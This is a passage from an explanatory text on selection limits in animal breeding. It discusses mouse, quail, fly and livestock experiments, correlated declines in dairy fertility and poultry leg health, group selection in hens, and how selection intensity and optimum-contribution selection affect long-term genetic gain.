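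To test this idea, Hillis and colleagues simulated mice with 2,096 genes affecting running, most of them with small effects. In 100 simulations, genes and random environmental influences determined how far each mouse ran, with no upper limit. In another 100, each mouse also had a maximum distance, which was partly heritable. The lines with a maximum reached a definite plateau, while gains in the others became smaller but did not clearly stop within 61 generations.

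The researchers set the constraint to stop the mice at about 16,000 revolutions a day, roughly where the real lines stopped, so the plateau in the simulation is not independent evidence for such a constraint. The simulations without the constraint are more informative. They suggest that a gradual loss of variation would not have stopped the lines so abruptly, at least if the trait depends on as many genes as the model assumes.

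The constraint did not explain why the set of genes that differed between selected and control lines changed so much between generations 22 and 61. In simulations with the constraint, 31.5% of the genes that differed significantly at generation 22 still did at generation 61, compared with 33.3% in simulations without it. Allowing for sampling errors lowered the 31.5% to 22.7%, but the figure in the real mice was only 9%. The simulations also predicted slightly more detectable differences at generation 61 than at generation 22, whereas the researchers found fewer.

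Hillis and colleagues suspect that interactions between genes, which their model omits, account for some of this. The model also fails to reproduce a decline in the selection differential. In the real experiment, the chosen mice's lead over their litter-mates shrank over the generations, and this weaker selection may have contributed to the plateau.

### Crossing lines that have stopped

If chance has removed different useful gene versions from two lines that have stopped responding to selection, crossing the lines should allow further progress. A. Bult and C. B. Lynch tried this with mice that Lynch had selected for building larger or smaller nests. The lines had stopped responding at about generation 20. At generation 46, Bult and Lynch crossed large-nest lines with each other and small-nest lines with each other, then resumed selection. All four hybrid lines passed the old limits within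 about ten generations.

Hiramatsu and colleagues repeated the test with the running mice and found that crossing did not overcome the selection limit. At generation 68 they crossed two of the selected lines, then selected the hybrids for nine more generations alongside both parent lines. The first hybrids ran further than the average of the parent lines. From the sixth hybrid generation onwards, however, hybrid males ran no further than males of the parent lines, and hybrid females exceeded the parental average in only two of the later generations.

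The hybrids usually ran faster than the parent lines, but hybrid females often ran for less time. A gene that makes a mouse 10% faster but reduces its running time by 10% leaves the distance almost unchanged. If most of the remaining variation comes from genes of this kind, selection for distance will achieve very little. Eisen proposed a similar conflict to explain why litter weight stopped increasing in his mice.

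The genetic correlations support this explanation. In the original population, the estimated correlation between speed and running time was 0.49, but it was not clearly different from zero. The correlation was −0.86 in one parent line and −0.58 in the hybrids, and the estimate for the other parent line was too uncertain to interpret. In the hybrids, heritability was about 0.15 for running time but only 0.06 for total distance, and the latter estimate was not clearly above zero.

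By generation 68, however, the parent lines had lost most of their heritability for distance. Their inbreeding coefficients were about 0.71 and 0.72, which implies that chance alone had removed more than two thirds of their original variation. The experiment is therefore better evidence of why the mice remained at the limit than of why they reached it at generation 22. It also had only one hybrid line, and selection on that line began immediately. Bult and Lynch first allowed three generations of random mating, which gave the genes from the two parent lines more time to mix.

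Roberts crossed mouse lines that had stopped responding to selection for body weight. According to Clayton, Roberts's 1967 crosses between unrelated large lines produced further gains in size, but the mice became less fit and one line died out. Crosses between small lines produced no mice smaller than before.

The large lines must have had different useful versions of some genes, so the limit each reached was not the limit for mice in general. This agrees with Robertson's theory of limits in small populations. The small lines may all have fixed the same versions, or been close to a minimum workable size, much as the low maize lines were close to the minimum for a viable seed.

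Fruit fly experiments also support crossing. In *Genetic differences between populations of Drosophila melanogaster for a quantitative trait*, López-Fanjul and Hill (1973) selected small lines for fewer bristles, then crossed lines and selected again, which produced a further response. Clayton cites another fly experiment, by H. Osman and Robertson, in which flies exceeded earlier limits after crossing. Osman and Robertson concluded that small population sizes had caused those limits.

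Crossing can also reveal useful variation within a single stopped line. Falconer selected mice for litter size for 64 generations and raised it by about 20%, with no apparent gain in the last 20 or so generations. He then bred several inbred lines from these mice and crossed them. Clayton reports that the crosses unexpectedly outperformed the selected line. The line probably still carried harmful recessive versions of genes, which selection removes only slowly. Inbreeding exposes them, so breeders can discard the worst inbred lines before crossing the rest.

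### Quail on a poor diet

Environmental limits are easier to remove than genetic ones. *Long term selection for four-week body weight in Japanese quail* (Marks, 1977) describes 40 generations of selection on a good diet and on a poor one. The poor diet contained less protein and added thiouracil, a drug that suppresses the thyroid gland. Marks later moved some descendants of the birds on the poor diet (line T) to better diets.

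| Line | Origin | Protein in diet | Thiouracil in diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Start of experiment | 28% | None |
| T | Start of experiment | 20% | 0.2% |
| R | Branch of T, generation 20 | 20% | None |
| S | Branch of T, generation 27 | 28% | 0.2% |

According to Groen Kennisnet, line T stopped gaining at about generation 25, but its branches on better diets made further progress. Line S is the more direct test because Marks founded it after line T had stopped. Line S birds still received the drug, so the extra protein must have made the difference. Line R began before line T stopped and shows only that birds without the drug kept gaining after that.

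Hill instead reports that lines P and T in the same experiment both responded for 97 generations, almost linearly after about the first 20. Both accounts draw on Marks (1996), in *Long-Term Selection for Body-Weight in Japanese-Quail Under Different Environments*. They are compatible if line T stopped responding only temporarily, since a few generations without a response would barely alter the trend over 97.

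In that case, the poor diet delayed the gains in line T but did not permanently limit them. Poor soil may have held back the high protein maize line in a similar way until the researchers added nitrogen.

### Racehorses and greyhounds

These tests are hard to apply to racehorses, so the cause of their apparent plateau remains unsettled. Hill points out that winning times in the Kentucky Derby have changed little since about 1950 and that the race record dates from 1973. Winning times in the English Greyhound Derby follow a similar pattern.

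Racehorses seem to have heritable variation in performance. B. Gaffney and E. P. Cunningham estimated in 1988 that the heritability of performance ratings was almost 50%. They calculated that the breed should have improved substantially, but winning times had not. The heritability estimate may be too high, because the offspring of successful stallions often get better trainers. The ratings are also relative to a horse's rivals, so they can't show directly whether the whole breed is getting faster.

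Hill considered four explanations and found a weakness in each:

- Breeders may not select strongly for speed. But successful racehorses are prized as sires and get the best mates.
- Thoroughbreds descend from a narrow group of founders and may lack variation. But mutation has had more than two centuries to supply more.
- Horses may have reached a physiological limit. But cheetahs run faster, and genetic change could alter a horse's physiology.
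- New mutations may all make horses slower, which is the explanation Hill preferred. But in a sense this also implies a physiological limit.

He added that breeders might reject odd-looking horses before racing them. They would then be selecting against any mutation that increased speed but also gave a horse an unusual build.

The winning times may also be a poor measure of the breed. They come from one race a year and depend on the track, the weather and the pace of the other runners. Trotters, which usually race pulling a light cart, did continue to improve. Hill cites an analysis showing that genetic change reduced their times over a fixed distance by about 5% in the 20 years from 1976.

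In 2015, Patrick Sharman and Alastair Wilson disputed the claim that Thoroughbred speeds had stagnated. They analysed a much larger set of British race times, allowed for the softness of the ground, and found that horses were still getting faster, especially over sprint distances. The Kentucky Derby, at about 2 km, is too long to show an improvement in sprinting.

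## What happens to traits that nobody selected for

A population can respond to selection for decades while its fertility or health declines. Breeders see only the traits they record, so they may not notice the decline until it is large. The decline is usually a correlated response, a change that selection on one trait causes in another.

### How selection on one trait changes another

Many genes affect more than one trait, which geneticists call pleiotropy. In dairy cattle, for example, the version of the gene *DGAT1* that raises fat yield lowers milk and protein yield. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019), in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, found that the frequencies of the gene's versions have hardly changed since the mid-1980s. Breeders wanted more fat, milk and protein, so their selection apparently favored different versions at once.

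Genes can also change together because they are close together on a chromosome. If a version that raises milk yield is near one that harms fertility, parents usually pass on both, and selection for milk makes both more common. This process, called hitchhiking, is strongest where paired chromosomes rarely exchange segments. Ma and colleagues describe such a stretch on cattle chromosome 23, where modern Holsteins have lost variation across a large group of immune genes. Selection at only a few points in or near the stretch could have affected all of it.

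Competition for the body's resources often explains why one gene helps one trait and harms another. A cow that turns more of her feed into milk has less energy for everything else. Hill points out that cows lose weight early in lactation and may not be fertile until they start to regain it. Brito and colleagues trace this "resource allocation theory" to work by J. M. Rendel in 1963. They expect this competition to matter more on farms that buy less feed and have less control over the animals' environment.

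### A loss too small to see

As with leg strength in the farmer's flock, the loss in any one generation can be too small to notice. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites estimates for daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day period. Its heritability is 0.04, and its genetic correlation with protein yield is −0.18. Suppose that protein yield has a heritability of 0.25 and that a breeder keeps the top 20% of cows on protein alone, so the selection intensity is 1.4. By the correlated-response formula, the change in pregnancy rate per generation is then

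1.4 × √0.25 × √0.04 × (−0.18) = −0.025 standard deviations.

Protein yield rises by 0.35 standard deviations in one generation, while pregnancy rate falls by about an eighth of the standard deviation of its breeding values. That standard deviation is only a fifth of the total, because nearly all the variation in pregnancy rate comes from the environment. Over ten generations, the decline adds up to more than one standard deviation of breeding values.

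Reversing the decline is slow for the same reason. If the breeder selected equally hard on pregnancy rate alone, it would rise by 1.4 × 0.04, or 0.056 standard deviations, in one generation. That would make up for little more than two generations of selection on protein.

### Holsteins since 1964

According to Hill, the average milk yield of US Holsteins doubled from about 6,000 kg to 12,000 kg in almost 50 years, and about half of the increase was genetic. He also cites estimates that fertility fell by around 1% a year. Farm management changed over the same period, so national records alone cannot show that selection caused the decline.

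The University of Minnesota has kept a group of Holsteins without selection since 1964, alongside a group selected for high milk yield, and manages both the same way. Between 1964 and 2004, the average US Holstein's annual milk yield rose by 79%, and the time cows took to conceive rose by about 30 days. Ma and colleagues report that the selected cows followed this national trend. The unselected cows did not change in either trait, so selection for milk was almost certainly the cause.

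Ma and colleagues then compared the DNA of selected and unselected cattle and found 234 regions that selection had affected. Of these, 125 contained or lay near genes with known roles in fertility, though a search that broad would find some fertility genes by chance. In those 125 regions, genetic variants that raised milk yield had a stronger tendency to lower pregnancy rate than they did across the genome as a whole, which is stronger evidence than the count.

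Selection had not fixed any of the gene versions examined. After 40 years, the cattle still had variation that breeders could use to improve milk yield and to reverse the decline in fertility.

### Longer shins without heavier mice

To reverse such a decline without reducing milk yield, breeders have to change one trait while maintaining or improving another that is genetically correlated with it. Marchini, Sparrow and colleagues (2014), in *Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass*, tested how hard this is by breeding two lines of mice, called Longshanks, for a longer tibia (shin bone) at unchanged body mass. Tibia length had a heritability of about 0.5 and body mass about 0.4. The genetic correlation between them was 0.40 in one line and 0.48 in the other.

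The researchers ranked the mice on both traits, in effect selecting for longer tibias and against greater mass. After 14 generations, the selected mice had the same body mass as control mice, but their tibias were 9% to 13% longer, a difference of about 3.5 standard deviations.

The chosen parents' tibias averaged about 2% longer than the mean, or roughly two thirds of a standard deviation. The correlated-response formula predicts that if the researchers had achieved this by selecting on tibia length alone, body mass would have risen by 0.13 standard deviations per generation, or nearly two standard deviations in total.

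The two traits could change separately because much of the inherited variation in tibia length is independent of body mass. The independent share is 1 − r_A², where r_A is the genetic correlation. This share is 81% for a correlation of 0.44, and would be 19% for 0.9 and zero for 1.

Marchini and colleagues calculated that the correlation still slowed the lengthening of the tibia. It also kept the mice from becoming lighter, because the genes for longer tibias added mass while the researchers were selecting against it. Even allowing for the correlation, the tibias should have lengthened by 15% in one line and 13% in the other, but they gained only about 10%. The researchers suspect that much of this shortfall arose during a few generations in which both traits fell, probably because of conditions in the mouse rooms.

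### The selection index and its price

Livestock breeders usually improve several traits together by using a selection index, a single score that combines them. They rank animals on the score and apply a cut-off to it as they would to any one trait. The main US dairy index, Net Merit, is a sum of the form

index = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + a₃u₃ + …

where each u is an animal's estimated genetic merit for a trait and each a is the extra lifetime profit from one more unit of that trait if the others stay the same. In the current version, described by USDA (2026), the US Department of Agriculture, a pound of butterfat is worth $5.01, a percentage point of daughter pregnancy rate $6 and an extra month in the milking herd $30. Large body size has a negative value because big cows eat more.

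The department's first index, in 1971, covered only milk and fat. The table shows how the emphasis has changed since then. The rows do not add up to 100% because the table leaves out some traits in the index, such as udder health and feed efficiency.

| Year | Milk, fat and protein | Longevity and cow survival | Pregnancy and conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1994 | 74% | 20% | 0% |
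| 2003 | 55% | 11% | 7% |
| 2010 | 35% | 22% | 11% |
| 2025 | 39% | 18% | 6% |

Each added trait slows progress in the others, because the best animals for one trait are rarely the best for all. If two traits are uncorrelated, equally heritable and equally valuable, selecting on their sum gives each trait 1/√2, or 71%, of the gain it would get from selection on that trait alone. With ten such traits, the figure is 32%. The combined gain is still larger than the gain from selecting on one trait, and with two traits it is 1.41 times as large.

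USDA expects a decade of selection on the Net Merit index to raise milk yield genetically by 1,537 pounds, or about 700 kg. By the same formula, equally intense selection on milk alone would add about 3,970 pounds. Butterfat has more weight in the index, and its expected gain is 78% of what selection on butterfat alone would achieve.

Spreading selection over more traits may also help gains last. Ma and colleagues found that about 35% of the DNA markers they tested changed in frequency by at least 10 percentage points in the first 20 years of selection after 1964, but only about 10% did in the next 20. They link the slowdown to the traits that the department added to its evaluations after 1985. Brito and colleagues expect a broader index to preserve more variation, since animals with quite different genes can earn similar scores.

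Selection on an index maximises the total value of its traits, so a trait with a small weight can still decline if improving more valuable traits makes it worse. In its 2025 calculations, USDA expected daughter pregnancy rate to fall by 0.2 percentage points over a decade despite its positive weight. USDA's index counts health only as far as it affects a farm's profit and gives animal welfare no monetary value of its own.

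### Did dairy fertility recover?

US breeders have been able to select directly on daughter pregnancy rate since 2003. Cows' pregnancy rates have risen since 2000, but *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* (2021) reports that they rose more than estimated genetic merit did, so better management, including programmes that use hormones to time insemination, must have contributed.

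Until this year, the official estimates showed little genetic recovery in fertility. According to preliminary figures in the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *National dairy genetic index update base change set for April 2025*, the milk yield that Holsteins transmit to their daughters rose by 750 pounds in five years. Over the same period, the transmitted pregnancy rate fell by 0.2 percentage points, while the transmitted conception rate per insemination rose by 0.5 points.

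*Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) describes a fault that the council then found in its method. The old calculation assumed that all farmers start breeding their cows 50 days after calving. Many now wait longer on purpose, and the calculation could count this delay as poor fertility. Since August 2026 the council has allowed for each herd's waiting period, and the genetic trend for pregnancy rate is now upward. The average estimate for Holstein bulls rose by 1.22 percentage points between the April and August evaluations, according to the council's *August 2026 Evaluation Recap*.

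The council stresses that the cattle did not change between April and August. The revision means that breeders had been improving fertility and yield together for some years without being able to see it. The revision does not undermine the evidence for the earlier decline, because the Minnesota researchers managed their selected and unselected cows in the same way.

The heritability of pregnancy and conception rates is still only about 1% to 3% in the council's revised figures, but the genetic differences between cows matter on farms. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* describes a comparison of cows after their first calving, under the same reproductive management. The quarter with the best DNA-based estimates for pregnancy rate conceived 30 days sooner than the worst quarter. That difference is about as large as the decline between 1964 and 2004.

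### Are fast-growing chickens less healthy?

In 1998 Wendy Rauw and colleagues reviewed the side effects of selection in farm animals and argued that they were a general problem. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* (2012) restates their conclusion that animals from populations selected for high production efficiency appear to be more at risk of behavioural, physiological and immune problems. The paper suggests that selection directs resources towards production, leaving too little for other demands, and that traits outside the breeding goal are especially likely to suffer. It also cites a meta-analysis in which selection for faster growth in poultry had a large negative effect on immune function.

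Broilers are an obvious test because they now grow several times faster than they did in the 1950s. The studies Hill reviews, which compared them with unselected control flocks, also recorded deaths and, for Aviagen's lines, leg health.

| Comparison | Older birds | Modern birds |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths by 42 days, 1957 and 2001 strains | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Deaths by 56 days, 1957 and 2001 strains | 4.0% | 6.8% |
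| Deaths by 42 days, 1972 and 2005 lines | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Good leg health, 1972 and 2005 lines | 68% | 75% |

More of the modern birds had died by any given age, but fewer had died by any given weight, because they reached it much sooner. The turkey comparison fits Rauw's argument less well. Mortality was slightly higher in the unselected 1966 strain than in the 2003 strain, though the difference was not statistically significant.

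The 2005 birds had better legs because breeders had selected for them. Hill notes that leg traits had been getting worse until then. Neeteson, Avendaño and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding*, describe how their employer, Aviagen, did this. Staff examine the legs of every candidate and reject any bird with a defect. Since 1989 they have also used a hand-held X-ray device to find tibial dyschondroplasia, an abnormal mass of cartilage at the top of the shin bone that may not be visible from outside.

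In Aviagen's data, live weight and leg defects have a genetic correlation of 0.24, so heavier birds tend to have worse legs. The correlation is weak enough that every hatch includes some birds that are better than average in both traits, and the company breeds from those. Neeteson and colleagues show that the conflict persisted within each year from 2005 to 2022, but body weight, leg strength and survival all improved over the whole period. Canadian government data also show fewer leg problems since 1995, although the recording criteria changed in 2008.

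Other researchers are less reassured. *In pursuit of a better broiler* (2022) argues that the imbalance between muscle and bone is likely to get worse every year. Broilers reach about 2 kg at ever younger ages, but their skeletons still take 23 to 27 weeks to mature. Surveys cited in *Differences in hindlimb morphology of ducks and chickens* (2015) put leg weakness at 15% to 30% of broilers. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* (2024) gives figures from 9.2% to 57% for tibial dyschondroplasia, though it agrees that selection against the condition has made it less common. According to *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* (2026), researchers still find that genes for greater body weight tend to impair walking in turkeys.

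Both sides may be right, since they often make different comparisons. Today's broilers can have better legs than those of the 1990s and still walk worse than slow-growing breeds. *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* (2026) finds that fast-growing lines generally have a poorer gait and are less active. It cautions against blaming growth alone, because selection has also enlarged the breast and changed how birds carry their weight. Neeteson and colleagues report that survival differs by only about two percentage points between Aviagen's conventional and slower-growing birds, but birds that survive to slaughter can still be lame.

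The evidence supports Rauw's warning about neglected traits better than the idea that high production must harm health. Fertility in dairy cows and leg health in broilers both deteriorated while breeders concentrated on yield or growth, and both improved after breeders selected for them.

### Hens that harm their cage-mates

Selection can also reduce the trait it is meant to improve if the breeder ranks animals individually and ignores their effects on each other. Suppose a gene makes a hen more aggressive, so that she lays five more eggs a year but each of her eight cage-mates lays two fewer. Ranked individually, she looks like one of the best birds. Once every hen in the cage carries the gene, each gains five eggs a year from her own aggression but loses 16 to that of her cage-mates, a net loss of 11.

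Geneticists call a gene's influence on other animals an indirect genetic effect. In the 1960s Bruce Griffing showed that selecting the best individuals makes social interactions worse if the genes that help their carriers tend to harm others. He recommended selecting whole groups of relatives instead. Relatives share many genes, so a family that carries the harmful genes performs badly as a group.

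William Muir tested this with a commercial strain of laying hens. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (2014) explains that he housed the daughters of each cock together in nine-bird cages and kept or rejected each family as a whole, based on survival and egg production. He did not trim the hens' beaks, which farmers commonly do to limit injuries from pecking. Between generations 2 and 6, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as among unselected hens housed alone. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) reports that eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Much of that increase must have come from better survival, because the measure includes hens that die early.

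In a later experiment, Muir's team compared these hens with unselected controls and with a new sample of the commercial strain. The company had continued to improve its strain for about 20 years by selecting for productivity in single cages. In single cages, the commercial hens laid the most eggs, followed by the group-selected hens and then the controls. In 12-bird cages, the group-selected hens laid the most. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of them had died, compared with 54% of the controls and 89% of the commercial hens.

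The company had therefore improved the trait it measured while making its birds much worse at living together. Death rates are lower on ordinary farms, where trimmed beaks and dim lighting limit pecking.

Muir and colleagues found that housing can affect the results of selection even when the breeder selects individual birds. They selected two populations of Japanese quail for body weight by the same method, but housed one in family groups and the other in random groups. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* (2013) reports gains of 1.30 g per round of mating in the family groups and 0.13 g in the random groups, with five rounds to a generation. The smaller gain was not clearly different from zero, so a breeder who saw only the randomly housed quail might have concluded that they had reached a selection limit. Mortality from fighting and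 cannibalism was also lower in the family groups, 6.6% compared with 8.5%.

Muir and colleagues also tried an index that combined each quail's own growth with its estimated effect on cage-mates. It worked much better than ordinary selection in random groups but fell short of the theoretical gain. They attributed the shortfall mainly to errors in the estimated genetic variances and correlations, which selection also changes.

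Group selection reduces long-term progress. The breeder keeps or rejects whole families, so inbreeding builds up faster and the population loses more variation by chance. Housing relatives together but selecting individuals reduces this problem. This is harder with laying hens, because the breeder has to find out which hen in a shared cage laid each egg.

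## Whether selecting harder gains more in the end

Any strict cutoff reduces genetic variation, as does rejecting whole families of hens. The next generation gains more, but it has fewer parents, so chance removes variation faster and later gains shrink.

### Why keeping half goes furthest

Suppose a breeder measures T animals in every generation and keeps a fraction p of them. If we take the effective population size, N, to be simply the number of parents, then N = Tp. The selection intensity is z/p, where z is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. Robertson multiplied the two:

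N × i = Tp × z/p = Tz.

The limit to selection depends on N × i, so it is highest when the cut-off is at the tallest point of the curve. This point is the average, and a cut-off there keeps exactly half the animals. Because the curve is symmetrical, keeping 80% leads to the same limit as keeping 20%, but takes four times as long to approach it.

The table takes a small version of the farmer's flock, with 100 birds weighed each generation, and applies the rule that the total gain is 2N times the first gain.

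| Fraction kept | First gain | After 10 generations | After 25 | After 50 | After 100 | Eventual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88 g | 0.70 kg | 1.27 kg | 1.62 kg | 1.74 kg | 1.75 kg |
| 20% | 70 g | 0.63 kg | 1.31 kg | 2.01 kg | 2.58 kg | 2.80 kg |
| 30% | 58 g | 0.54 kg | 1.19 kg | 1.98 kg | 2.83 kg | 3.48 kg |
| 50% | 40 g | 0.38 kg | 0.89 kg | 1.58 kg | 2.53 kg | 3.99 kg |

A farmer who keeps 10% of the flock gains 2.2 times as much in the first generation as one who keeps 50%. The 50% flock does not overtake the 10% flock until about generation 52, but it eventually gains 2.3 times as much. After 100 generations, the 50% flock is still slightly behind one in which the farmer keeps 20%.

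The advantage of keeping half is smaller if a few genes of large effect produce most of the variation. In the earlier example of a flock with 200 genes worth 20 g each, whose gain cannot exceed 2 kg, the flock eventually gains 1.93 kg if the farmer keeps 50 of every 100 birds weighed, and 1.41 kg if he keeps 10. If he weighs 1,000 birds, the flock gains almost the full 2 kg with either fraction, because even 100 parents preserve nearly every useful gene version. Robertson found the same pattern in an imaginary population with genes of unequal frequency. Even with only 50 animals measured, a wide range of fractions led to almost the same limit.

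### The best cut depends on the deadline

Few breeders can afford to wait for selection to reach its limit. *Optimizing Breeding Program Design* (Armidale Animal Breeding Summer Course, 2006) points out that a breeder who kept half the animals might go out of business long before the policy paid off.

In 1970 Robertson worked out what fraction of animals a breeder should select to gain the most by a particular generation, t. The best fraction depends on t/T, where T is the number of animals measured in each generation. It is very low when t/T is small and rises towards 50% as t/T grows. A company that measures 10,000 birds per generation and plans 20 generations ahead has a ratio of 0.002, so it should select very hard.

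Frankham (1977), in *Optimum selection intensities in artificial selection programmes*, tested this prediction against 50 generations of selection for bristle number in fruit flies. The experiment included lines of 10, 20 and 40 pairs of parents, and researchers selected 10%, 20% or 40% of the flies. Frankham compared lines with the same total number of flies scored per generation.

| t/T | Predicted best fraction |
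|---|---|
| 0.04 | 5% |
| 0.13 | 10% |
| 0.18 | 13% |
| 0.36 | 19% |
| 0.71 | 28% |

Up to a ratio of about 0.18, the lines ranked as predicted in six of seven comparisons. Above that ratio, the prediction failed in all five comparisons. The lines selected at 20% did worse than expected and those at 40% did better. The results varied a lot between replicate lines, so chance may explain some of the failures.

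Frankham thought the most likely explanation was that harder selection pushes N further below the number of parents, because the best families supply more than their share of later parents.

Robertson estimated this effect in 1961. Frankham calculated from that work that N in the fly lines would be about 79% of the number of parents when researchers kept 40% of the flies, 65% when they kept 20%, and 45% when they kept 10%. Hill notes in *Impact of selection on effective population size* that Robertson's method exaggerates the effect because it ignores that the competition also improves each generation. N. R. Wray and R. Thompson corrected this in 1990 and still found that selection could raise the rate of inbreeding by about 75%.

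If the same happens in the farmer's flock, keeping half will overtake keeping 10% well before generation 52. However, this explanation does not fully account for the fly results, because it implies that the lines selected at 10% should have suffered most, and they did not. Among the lines where researchers scored 200 flies a generation, the 10% line was still ahead after 50 generations.

R. G. Ruano and colleagues found a clearer cost of hard selection in flour beetles selected for egg laying. *Effect of different selection intensities on selection response in egglaying* (1975) reports that the short-term responses matched the predictions. The predictions later became less accurate in the most strongly selected lines, mainly because those beetles had become inbred.

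In *Strategies to improve on selection based on estimated breeding values*, Pook, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in simulations on the scale of a small breeding company. They simulated 50 generations of truncation selection among 1,000 animals, with the best 40 males and 100 females as parents. With 30% fewer parents, the population had gained up to 10% more by generation 15, but its inbreeding was 42% higher. The schemes with more parents caught up between generations 35 and 50.

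In the standard scheme, about three quarters of the genes affecting the trait had become fixed by generation 50. Of these fixed genes, 23% had kept only the worse version. Robertson's warning about chance losses therefore applies even with 140 parents, at least in a simulation with 1,000 genes and no new mutation to restore lost versions.

### A fixed budget of individuals

A breeder may instead have a fixed total of C animals to raise and measure, spread over any number of generations. Barton and Paixao (2013), in *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?*, solved this problem with programmers as well as breeders in mind, since a program also uses computing time to test each candidate solution.

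Their model is haploid, meaning that each individual has one copy of every gene instead of two. Chance then removes a fraction 1/N of the variance each generation, twice the rate in a chicken. The model also assumes that all variation is heritable, so the response in one generation is i × √V, where V is the variance. Because √V falls by a fraction of about 1/(2N) each generation, the total gain after G generations is

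2N × i × √V × (1 − e^(−G/2N)).

If the breeder measures M individuals per generation and keeps a fraction p, then N = pM and the budget lasts for G = C/M generations. Writing x for G/2N and substituting, we get

total gain = √(VC) × √2 × (i√p) × (1 − e^(−x))/√x.

The breeder can maximise the last two factors separately. The first, i√p, peaks at 0.636 when p is 27%, and the second peaks at 0.638 when x is about 1.26. The maximum gain is therefore 0.574 × √(VC), with about 1.21 × √C individuals in each generation. These values are from Barton and Paixao's submitted manuscript.

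The gain rises only with the square root of the budget, so doubling the gain takes four times as many individuals. Each generation is then twice as large, and there are twice as many generations.

The result also applies to the farmer's chickens, although they have two copies of each gene. They lose variance half as fast, but because most of the variation in their weight is not heritable, the response is proportional to the additive genetic variance rather than its square root. These two differences cancel, so the best fraction is still 27%. If the farmer can weigh 10,000 birds in total, she should weigh about 121 a generation for 82 generations and keep 33 each time, for a total gain of about 2.9 kg. If she instead weighs 1,000 birds a generation for ten generations and keeps 10%, she gains only about 0.86 kg but finishes 72 generations sooner.

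Robertson suspected in 1960 that a breeder could start with a large population and shrink it later, because the surviving useful gene variants would by then be common and harder to lose. He could not say how fast to shrink it. Barton and Paixao's method gives a schedule, but it depends on the remaining budget and does not account for these variants becoming more common.

Suppose the most that can still be gained is A × √(VC), where C is the remaining budget. One more generation uses a fraction M/C of the budget and 1/(pM) of the variance. Because of the square root, this reduces future gain by a proportion equal to half the sum of those two fractions. The loss is smallest when the fractions are equal, which makes M equal to √(C/p) and the loss A × √V/√p. On the best schedule, this loss must equal the generation's own gain, i × √V, so A = i√p. A is largest when p is 27%, as before, and its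 value there is 0.64.

The submitted manuscript instead gives a fraction of 39% and a coefficient of 0.88 for the shrinking population. The difference seems to come from the step that adds up the gains over time, where the rate at which variance disappears depends on all the individuals measured when it should depend only on the parents. The correction doesn't change the square-root rule, which the published abstract gives without coefficients, but it cuts the advantage of a shrinking population over a constant one from 54% to 11%.

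Barton and Paixao also simulated constant populations with 10,000 genes. The predictions worked well when the best number of parents was no more than about 50. With larger budgets, the gain fell below the prediction because selection, as well as chance, used up the variation.

### Letting some parents leave more offspring

So far, every animal above the cut-off has contributed equally. Breeders can improve the trade-off by changing how many offspring each parent leaves.

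Breeders can keep the best male and the best female from every family, as the researchers do with the running mice. When every pair contributes equally, N is twice the number of parents. But selection then acts only on differences within families, which account for half the additive variance. Robertson calculated that the larger N and the smaller variance cancel out, so the limit stays the same.

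Selecting on family averages can raise early gains by improving accuracy, but Robertson showed that it always lowers the limit for a given number of animals measured. He compared fly experiments by N × i adjusted for accuracy, the quantity that determines the limit. Its value was 31 when the best 20 of 100 individual flies were chosen, but only 9 when the best 2 of 10 half-sib families were chosen, with 20 flies in each, even though this took twice as many measurements.

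In *Simple method for increasing the response to artificial selection* (1984), M. A. Toro and B. M. Nieto proposed a better compromise. Many combinations of parents and offspring numbers give the same selection intensity, so they advised choosing the one that loses the least variation to chance. A farmer who weighs 100 birds could breed from the best 21 instead of the best 10, with each bird's number of offspring proportional to its lead over the cut-off. The selection intensity would still be 1.76, but the flock would lose variation only as fast as it would with 12.7 parents contributing equally. The 2N rule therefore predicts a 27% higher limit with no loss of immediate gain.

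This calculation ignores family relationships. Two excellent brothers carry many of the same gene versions, so using both preserves less variation than using two unrelated birds. Optimum-contribution selection takes this into account. A computer estimates every candidate's breeding value and its relationship to the others, then chooses the number of matings for each to maximise

average breeding value of the offspring − ω × average relationship in the population.

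The breeder sets the penalty, ω. When ω is zero, selection depends only on breeding value. In T. H. E. Meuwissen's 1997 version, the breeder sets a maximum rate of inbreeding instead.

Henryon, Ostersen and colleagues (2015), in *Most of the long-term genetic gain from optimum-contribution selection can be realised*, compared optimum-contribution selection with truncation selection in a simulated pig population. Both methods used 300 matings at a time. Truncation selection used the 10 best males equally, while optimum-contribution selection used about 13 in varying amounts. The table gives rates as percentages of the later rates under optimum-contribution selection.

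| Method | Gain, generations 6–8 | Inbreeding, generations 6–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation selection | 112 | 413 |
| Optimum-contribution selection | 109 | 114 |

Truncation selection at first gained about 3% faster than optimum-contribution selection, but inbreeding increased 3.6 times as fast. By generations 23 to 25, optimum-contribution selection was gaining 18% faster.

The result depends on the size of the penalty. With a penalty ten times smaller, the early gain was at most 5% higher, and the later rate of gain fell to 62% of the best value. With a penalty 100 times larger, the later rate fell to 34%, because the breeder gave up too much selection to avoid inbreeding. Henryon and colleagues also kept most of the benefit when they applied the method only to males, which is easier on a real farm.

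The 18% advantage is partly due to the competing scheme using only ten males, which is very few. Pook and colleagues compared optimum-contribution selection with truncation selection on 40 males and found a smaller benefit. One version of optimum-contribution selection raised the total gain over 50 generations by 2.3% and lowered inbreeding by 10%. Another raised the gain by 4.5% and lowered inbreeding by 26%, but it trailed truncation selection for about the first 25 generations.

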